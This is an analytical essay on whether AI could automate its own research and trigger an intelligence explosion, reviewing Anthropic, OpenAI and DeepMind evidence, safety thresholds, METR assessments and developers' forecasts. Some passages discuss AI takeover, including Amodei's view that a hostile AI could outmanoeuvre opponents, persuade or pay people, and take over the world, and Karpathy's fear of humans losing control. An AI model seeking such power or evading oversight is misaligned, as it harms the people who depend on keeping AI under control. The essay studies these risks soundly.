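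Continuity lets developers test safeguards on each generation of AI and fix them before the next. But in the example, a team that needs six months to build a safeguard could keep up at first and would then fall behind. Shah and colleagues propose having AI do most of the safety research too. Their plan for handling rapid progress therefore depends on premise 4 becoming true of safety research at about the same time as it becomes true of capabilities research.

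There is reasonably good evidence that broad measures of ability improve continuously. Shah and colleagues cite work that predicted scores on large collections of tasks to within 20 percentage points when training computation rose tenfold. Scores on individual tasks sometimes leap, but rarely from chance to above 90%, and some leaps occur because the scoring method makes gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and then 99%, its score rises from under 1% to 11%, 35% and then 90%.

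That explanation is less reassuring when applied to premise 3. A long plan also fails if one essential step fails, so a gradual gain in reliability could quite suddenly let a model complete plans it used to fail at. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes would depend less on getting every step right, but that ability might itself improve quickly.

A new training technique could also break the pattern. Shah and colleagues consider a large jump of this kind unlikely but don't rule one out. Epoch AI has since found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-time jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times faster than that of other models. Those data show performance over time, so they can't establish a jump relative to inputs, but they suggest that one successful technique can make an extrapolation out of date.

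### Anthropic's evidence on AI building AI

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, in June 2026, fourteen months after Google DeepMind's plan. The report draws on Anthropic's own records, whereas Google DeepMind argued mostly from outside research. It defines recursive self-improvement as AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A lab where AI did all the work would meet this definition even if each new model took a year, so the definition describes premise 4 in its complete form and leaves premise 5 open. Anthropic says it has not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it is not inevitable.

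As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the number of lines, not their value. The median respondent in its staff poll estimated a productivity gain of about four times.

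A fixed test gives a cleaner comparison between models. Anthropic gives each new model the same kind of task: speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training has become 52 times faster. The test also supplies the goal and the measure of success, which leaves out much of what research taste involves.

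Anthropic came closer to testing research taste by giving agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, over 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. And because the agents seem to have had far more working hours than the two researchers, the result is better evidence of how much research a lab can buy than of whether agents are better researchers than people.

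### Why the 129 research sessions are not a fair contest

The most direct evidence about research taste in Anthropic's report comes from 129 real sessions in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

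These percentages don't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. Suppose a researcher and a model each independently make a sound choice 80% of the time. If someone then selects only the researcher's bad choices, the model will still choose well in 80% of those cases, so it will look much better than the researcher even though they are equally good.

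Anthropic disclosed the selection and also checked 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong. There, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's step only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview and every decision resembles one group or the other, about 68% of all decisions would have to be detours for the model to beat researchers half the time, which seems unlikely for skilled researchers.

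The judging may also favor the model's suggestion over the researcher's choice. The judge has evidence of how the researcher's choice turned out, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, so its flaws may not have come to light. A Claude judge may also give higher ratings to the way Claude models reason or write.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments and the selection affected them equally. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of almost nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. The data support Anthropic's modest claim that it is an "early signal" that models are getting better at research judgment.

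### Three futures and how likely Anthropic thinks they are

Anthropic describes three ways that AI development could go and gives a rough verdict on each, without probabilities.

| Future | Who directs the research | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls, but today's AI spreads through the economy | People | Not likely |
| Efficiency gains keep compounding | People, while AI does most of the work | Likely, on current evidence |
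| Full recursive self-improvement | AI | Plausible |

The trend might stall if more computing power and data can't produce research taste, or if the world can't produce enough chips and electricity. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce the judgment that research needs, which is a reservation about premise 2. It still thinks a stall is unlikely, mainly because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. This is a weak reason, since growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until shortly before it does.

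Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired research taste, because most advances come from many small experiments rather than flashes of insight. This argument supports a large speed-up but not indefinite compounding, because the work left to people would still limit the pace. Anthropic itself cites this general limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law, and has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

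In the third future, the supply of computing power determines how quickly AI improves. Anthropic accepts that this could happen but is more cautious about premise 6. It points out that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward a constitutionally scheduled election. Daily life might therefore change much more slowly than the lab does.

OpenAI described a similar future a few days later. Chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in a post, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, that within a few years AI doing AI research would become "the determining factor of the pace of progress". They called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. But their stated goal for 2028 is for AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in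 tandem with" its own researchers, which is closer to Anthropic's second future than its third. In December 2025, OpenAI had already described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

### Thresholds for automated research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each cover automated research in the frameworks that govern their safety precautions. These frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company should have stronger safeguards in place. The table summarises the 2025 versions, but the companies often revise the wording.

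| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. | AI fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months. |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. | AI dramatically accelerates the growth of AI capability. |
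| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. |

These thresholds variously measure how much AI helps people, whether it can replace them, and how fast the field moves. A lab could cross OpenAI's lower threshold and still progress at about the same pace if a shortage of computing power delayed most of its experiments. AI might also double the pace of research without being able to replace a single junior employee, because it does some tasks very well and others badly.

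None of the thresholds requires premise 5 to be true. OpenAI would cross its higher threshold if AI made each generation of models arrive five times faster, even if the pace then held steady. The frameworks are therefore good evidence that the labs take premise 4 seriously, but little evidence about whether they expect an intelligence explosion.

A company can also set a threshold without expecting to cross it. Writing one takes little effort, while being unprepared for automated research could be disastrous, so a company that put the chance of crossing it at 3% would still have good reason to include it. Readers usually can't tell from the wording whether a company puts the chance at 3% or 90%.

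Other developers' early frameworks put less weight on automated AI research. Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's of August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control, but neither sets a threshold for automated research. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has included uncontrolled AI research among the risks it tests for, but the main commercial labs don't appear to have published comparable thresholds. The omission doesn't show that these companies reject premise 4, since they may just publish less or see faster research only as a benefit.

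### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic has since updated its threshold for automated AI research, as listed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and now compares the acceleration from AI with a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

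METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous report, writing in a May review that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

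METR also spent 11 weeks investigating the pace of research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times faster. So even with perfect measurements, people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two, depending on whether they counted the other causes.

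In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), both METR's and Anthropic's researchers report significant uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence. Measuring a doubled pace at one time also doesn't show that the pace will double again. However, METR looked for obstacles that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year and found no obvious ones, which is mild evidence for premise 5.

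Outside testers are finding it harder to measure whether a model could replace researchers. In June, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended task, the model had focused on poorly chosen measures of success, a failure of research taste. But METR's hardest software tasks were no longer hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the measurement problem as growing. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. If this continues, judging whether a company has crossed a threshold will increasingly depend on the company's own account.

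### Whether companies act on what they write

Anthropic has kept hiring software engineers while Claude writes most of its code, although a company might be expected to stop hiring developers if AI will soon do their work. The bottleneck in human code review may be one reason, since additional engineers can check more of Claude's code.

Anthropic's hiring is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't replaced its developers yet, and it fits the company's second future, where people still direct the work. But it is weak evidence about the longer term, because a company that expected full automation in two years could still profit from hiring engineers today, especially if a lead of a few months over its rivals is worth billions of dollars.

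Spending on computers is just as hard to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has about $750 billion in computing commitments. A company might commit that much because it believes computing power will soon determine the pace of research, or because it expects to sell a lot of AI. The share that Anthropic spends on its own research would be better evidence of what it believes, because it could sell that computing power to customers instead.

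Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists conduct by the company that he thinks conflicts with its warnings, including heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research. He also objects that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei regards the spending as ordinary business and says the policy needed flexibility. He argues that a company has to be at the frontier to raise the whole industry's standards.

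Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that stopping on its own would achieve much less. Its conduct is consistent with that statement. But racing ahead is weak evidence of what the company believes about capability, because a developer might race if it accepts premises 4 and 5 but distrusts rival labs, or if it doubts both premises and wants a larger market share.

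The registration statement Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public is a different kind of evidence, because the law penalises companies that mislead investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, three days before it published *When AI builds itself*, and the full document became public in October. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for the rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

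The length of these warnings is a poor guide to what a company expects. A company can get into legal trouble for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but rarely for listing one that doesn't, so lawyers have good reason to include remote possibilities. Statements about the present are more informative. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic says in the filing that its own models write much of its code, and a rising proportion of it, and "increasingly perform our research". This is a factual claim to investors that premise 4 is already partly true at one lab. The claim also makes Anthropic's product look good, which gives the company a commercial reason to exaggerate, although doing so in a filing carries legal risk.

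In June, the Miami Herald suggested that investors could tell whether Anthropic meant its warnings about slowing down by checking whether they appeared among the risk factors in its IPO filing. The filing does include the warning that capabilities could advance faster than safety measures. It also acknowledges that the company's success depends on developing the best frontier models, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic stressed the need to keep releasing new ones. A stricter test would be whether the company delays a profitable model because its researchers conclude that AI has begun to improve faster than they can check it.

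## What leading developers say in essays and interviews

In essays and interviews, individual developers argue in their own names, contradict colleagues and sometimes change their minds, whereas companies write their safety plans and securities filings by committee. The people quoted most often are founders, chief executives and famous researchers, so their views can't show how common an opinion is among developers.

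### Whether language models can plan

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known case against premises 2 (present methods) and 3 (long-horizon planning) while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In talks and interviews in 2023 and 2024, he argued that a language model, which writes one token at a time, has some chance of taking its answer off course with each token. If that chance is 0.1%, the model has a 37% chance of staying on course for 1,000 tokens and less than a 0.01% chance of doing so for 10,000.

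The calculation assumes that a mistake is permanent. A model that notices and repairs 95% of its errors would produce 10,000 tokens without an unrepaired error about 61% of the time. Newer models do correct themselves, and they can complete much longer tasks. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark lists METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed rate of unrecoverable error.

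LeCun's other, stronger argument is that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves for a model to learn to plan from it. Planning means predicting what each possible action would lead to, then choosing between the results. In March 2024 he estimated that a large language model trains on about 20 trillion bytes of text, whereas a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes alone. He wants AI to learn a "world model" from video, predicting the important features of what happens next instead of every pixel. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on this.

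LeCun accepts premise 1 (no ceiling at human level), since he expects machines to surpass people in every domain eventually. His objection matters less for some dangers than for others. An AI with a poor grasp of physical objects might struggle to run a factory but could still write software, break into computers or do AI research.

In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described evidence that present methods can sustain very long efforts. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Noam Brown* (2026) that models do better the longer they think, and that running many agents in parallel avoids waiting years for an answer. OpenAI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, with 10,000 agents that generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel calculated that one person would need 4,000 years of full-time work to do that much thinking.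 Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, though, because a proof is either correct or not, and many real plans have no such test.

### Missing abilities and poor generalisation

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, agrees with LeCun that present methods lack something, but gives them more credit. In December 2025 he said that scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, although he thought one or two more breakthroughs would probably be needed. He most often says that models lack the ability to learn continually after training, plan over long periods, and perform consistently, since a model that wins mathematics medals can still fail at simple problems.

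Hassabis also sets an unusually high standard for creativity. One test he has suggested is whether an AI that knew only the physics of the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. At Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He expected coding and mathematics to be automated first because their answers are easy to check, but thought it was still unclear whether AI could improve itself without a human in the loop.

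Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies applied more data and computing power to one training method. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

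Sutskever argues that people have a better general method of learning than models do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but that might be because evolution has prepared human brains for vision and movement over millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people still learn them from far fewer examples than a model needs. Sutskever also doubts that children simply receive more data, since a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. This counts against LeCun's comparison of bytes.

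Sutskever predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. He therefore rejects premise 2 in its simple form. But he thinks a better method exists, expects the resulting AI to be extremely powerful, and told Patel that "the whole problem is the power". His doubts about today's models affect when and how such AI would be built, but leave most of the risk argument intact.

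Poor generalisation may also matter less for premise 4 (automated AI research) than for AI in general. A lab can compensate for slow learning by supplying enormous numbers of examples, if a computer can check the answers. Whether enough of AI research can be checked this way is the same question about research taste that divided the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then running an education start-up, spoke to Patel a month before Sutskever did. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, he said it would take about a decade to build agents that an employer would choose over an employee or an intern. He said existing agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well and didn't remember what people told them. When Patel asked why a decade rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching predictions succeed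 and fail, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

His work soon turned toward automating AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 he let a coding agent adjust a small language model's training code for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined the company in May to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. This work is consistent with his forecast, because an agent can be very useful for tuning code against a clear measure long before it can replace an employee. But it suggests that he takes partly automated AI research seriously enough to work on it.

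### Clark's bet on automated research

In a May 2026 essay, Clark puts the chance that AI research with no human involvement will be possible by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He means an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He calls the view reluctant and says he bases it mainly on public evidence, including these tests.

| Test | Task | Earlier best score | Later best score |
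|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real software problems | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Build systems for machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train small open models to do better on benchmarks | None given | 25–28%, against 51% for human teams (April 2026) |

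PostTrainBench is the most relevant to premise 4 because its human scores come from models that professional researchers trained for release. AI had scored about half as high.

Tests like these mostly measure engineering. Clark mainly argues, as Anthropic did a month later, that most AI progress needs persistence more than inspiration. Researchers enlarge a working system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. So even an uncreative AI could improve its successors, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

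Clark acknowledges evidence against his own position. He thought AI could already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but found it unclear how much research it could do. AI did not yet seem to him able to invent radically new ideas, although he saw tentative signs of creativity in mathematics and computer science. Ten years after "Move 37", a famously surprising move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, he could find no more impressive example. Even in mathematics, an attempt on about 700 open problems had yielded 13 solutions, of which the researchers considered one interesting. The Navier–Stokes result shows that this last piece of evidence was out of date within months.

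The case is weakest on whether AI has the research taste to choose the goal itself. Every test in the table, like Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, provides a goal and a way to score the result, so none of them measures that ability.

### Gradual take-off

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that AI will speed up its own development but expects the change to feel gradual. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that researchers' use of AI was a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He argued that exponential growth looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, so people will keep adapting to things that would once have amazed them.

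That is mostly a claim about how progress will feel. Altman also wrote that the rate of progress would obviously be very different if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. This comes close to accepting premise 5 (explosive gains). In a June 2026 post, he and Jakub Pachocki predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress, which is more direct but consistent with the earlier essay.

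When Patel asked Karpathy whether he expected an intelligence explosion after AGI, he said yes, "but it's business as usual", because automation has been compounding since the Industrial Revolution. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in economic statistics and found only the same steady growth, and he expected the same from AI. Economic output growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, so Karpathy means something very different by "intelligence explosion" than Good did.

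Karpathy was still worried. He thought the most likely outcome was that people would gradually lose understanding and control as they delegated more to competing autonomous systems.

### The case against an explosion

François Chollet worked at Google when he published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* in November 2017. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and above all a civilisation, which supplies the language, tools and knowledge that people think with, and that it is not a quantity inside a brain that can be increased indefinitely. He wrote that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things because their circumstances limit them. He also argued that no individual human can design an AI as capable as a human, and he saw no reason why one AI should succeed alone at what takes a whole society.

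He also pointed out that recursive self-improvement already exists in science, which produces tools that improve further research. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear despite exponential growth in funding and staff, because each advance exposes another bottleneck, such as harder problems or more time spent communicating.

The historical argument is weaker than it seems. Suppose the level of a technology depends on total research effort as described in the first section, with returns of r. If growing budgets double the effort every 20 years, the technology doubles r times in that period, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale whatever the value of r. We can't learn from human history what happens when the technology itself supplies the research effort. This objection doesn't refute Chollet's argument about bottlenecks, and the shortage of computing power for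 experiments is a good example of what he had in mind.

Yudkowsky replied in December 2017 that the environment can't explain everything, since humans and chimpanzees shared one for a long time but only humans built a civilisation. In 2024 Chollet said that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeats this remark. But in 2025, after leaving Google to found the AI lab Ndea, Chollet shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five because newer models could adapt to unfamiliar problems. He still rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, so his doubts about premises 2 and 5 are separable.

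Ege Erdil has changed his mind about an intelligence explosion. In April 2025, he was launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He and his co-founder then expected AGI in 2045 or later and didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). By November 2026, he was a researcher at Google DeepMind and gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years. His median date for full automation had moved to 2040.

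Those figures come from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress. Under Erdil's strict definition of the event, AI improves its own software by many orders of magnitude, enough to compress about ten years of progress into six months, with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. This twentyfold acceleration matches the highest estimate from the five researchers in Forethought's thought experiment. Erdil could therefore expect progress to accelerate for years and still give this event a low probability.

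Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expected faster research to remove current weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified that much confidence. Tadepalli (2026) describes their disagreement more precisely in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic supports the claim that AI is automating AI research, but people who expect a long wait usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts in everything. That step may require data from fields where nobody can simulate the answer.

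The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought even Erdil's probability was high enough to require a serious plan, and a 10–20% chance within three years would be alarming in almost any other industry.

### Leaders of Chinese labs

The leaders of China's main labs have published fewer detailed arguments about these premises, but several have stated ambitions as large as their American rivals'. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves that AGI might take two, five or ten years and would arrive within our lifetimes. He said there was no agreement on the route even inside DeepSeek. The company was betting partly on mathematics and code. He compared these to Go because a system can check its own answers and might become highly intelligent by teaching itself. This is a hopeful version of premise 2 and resembles the argument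 for automating checkable work first.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and only a starting point. In his account, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu therefore accepts premise 1 and recursive self-improvement in principle, but he did not say how fast the last stage would go. He was also announcing more spending on data centres to an audience of potential cloud customers.

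Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI might take over some people's work within five to ten years and most of the rest within 10 to 20. He thought this could put society under enormous strain. Some Chinese developers, then, also speak publicly about very capable AI as a danger, although Chen was worried about job losses rather than an AI that seizes power.

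### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the most careful account of premise 6 (decisive power) by any head of a frontier lab. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in five to ten years. The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on tasks for days or weeks without help, and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

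Amodei rejects two extreme views of powerful AI: that it would transform the world in seconds or days, and that it would add very little because data and social institutions already limit progress. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when other things are scarce. Amodei thinks people should ask the same question about extra intelligence, and he lists five limits on what it can add.

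| Limit | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time. |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more results from particle accelerators. |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a superb predictor can see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system. |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits. |
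| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light. |

Amodei expects the time experiments take to limit how much AI can speed up research in the short run. Suppose a new drug takes four years of thinking and six years of experiments and trials. AI that thinks a hundred times faster would reduce the total from ten years to just over six. In the longer run, he expects AI to find ways around some of these limits, for example by designing a laboratory test that replaces an animal study. If better methods also cut four years from the experiments and trials, the drug would take about two years.

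He is optimistic about biology for this reason. Major techniques such as gene editing often come from a few people, sometimes decades after they first became possible, which suggests talent is scarce. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. That would be a large speedup but a small return on the equivalent of at least ten million tireless scientists, so his forecast includes very steep diminishing returns.

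The essay is compatible with premises 1 to 4. The AI it describes exceeds the best humans, probably resembles today's language models, and completes tasks lasting weeks. In a footnote, Amodei says that powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI. He assumes some of this without arguing for it, since he sets aside when such AI will arrive to discuss what happens after it does. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

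In the same footnote, Amodei qualifies premise 5. He expects self-improvement to have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what smarter AI can do. This argument is stronger for biology than for AI research, where experiments run on computers and don't require waiting for cells to grow. The five limits mainly restrict how quickly better AI changes the outside world, which is the subject of premise 6.

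One of the limits Amodei describes on what AI can achieve depends on the AI's goals. He writes that an aligned AI, one that shares people's values, would not want to break laws or harm people to get results. A hostile AI might not respect those constraints. To gain power, it would also need only to outmanoeuvre its opponents, who face the same physical limits, rather than cure cancer or understand the whole economy.

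### What changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks how a national security adviser should respond if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world and could take ten actions for every one of ours. He thinks this AI "country" would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. The AI would have no body, but he points out that it could control existing robots, build new ones, or persuade and pay people to act for it.

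This states premise 6 much more strongly than anything in the first essay, but the two don't contradict each other, because the first essay is about solving scientific problems and this statement is about winning a conflict. Amodei's remaining doubt is about goals. He thinks some people who predict disaster mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof that AI will seek power, and that other people are wrong to treat AI as no more likely than a Roomba to turn on anyone. He understands LeCun to hold the second view. If so, LeCun's reassurance doesn't depend only on his doubts about planning.

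Amodei had also become more confident about premises 4 and 5. He said that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and that the resulting feedback loop was "gathering steam month by month". He predicted that the loop would accelerate rapidly, and thought a generation of AI might build the next one autonomously in as little as one to two years.

His earliest date for powerful AI moved later between the two essays, but he put more weight on early dates. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come "as early as 2026", then one to two years away. In January 2026 he again said it could be one to two years away, and gave "a very strong chance" that it arrives within the next few years. He added that many of its effects on society might take a few years longer, so some of the limits from the first essay remain.

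### Whether the warnings are salesmanship

One commercial explanation critics give for statements like these is hype. They argue that a company attracts investors and customers by saying its product may soon outthink humanity. Quartz wrote that Amodei delivered his 2026 warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported Clark's forecast alongside the launch of an Anthropic research agenda, which it called partly "a positioning play".

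The other explanation is regulatory capture, in which established companies encourage rules that burden their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later LeCun argued that the company was frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence.

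Calls for regulation count against the first explanation more than the second. Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models, and Amodei's 2026 essay calls for "judicious" laws. These are strange requests if the only aim is to sell more AI, but a critic who suspects regulatory capture would expect them. The details of the laws are more useful evidence. Amodei points out that the AI transparency laws in California and New York exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption protects start-ups, but not a large company such as Meta if it releases a model openly.

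People who have left the labs provide a partial check. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed development. He has recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Former staff can also have careers and reputations that depend on the danger being real, and those who leave because of their fears are more likely to speak publicly than those who leave for a better salary.

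Sceptics have commercial interests too. LeCun's company is based on the view that language models are the wrong approach. SSI had raised $3 billion when Sutskever argued that new ideas now matter more than enormous budgets, and he said SSI had enough computing power to prove its own ideas. Chollet's lab is also pursuing an alternative to simply scaling language models. Erdil became more open to an intelligence explosion after moving from a start-up to Google DeepMind, and an outsider can't tell whether the new employer, the new evidence or something else changed his mind. Dismissing every forecast made by someone with a financial stake would leave very few from people who build AI.

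Statements that don't help the speaker are better evidence of what developers believe. Amodei writes that AI's effect on productivity isn't yet responsible for much of US economic growth, and Clark says that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas. In a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These statements don't rule out exaggeration, but they make pure salesmanship a poor explanation. Todd's review of recent forecasts also found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

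### How to read a quotation

Many apparent disagreements come from different definitions of AGI, or from forecasts of different events.

| Speaker | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee or intern | About a decade |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
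| Amodei | January 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 1 to 2 years |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
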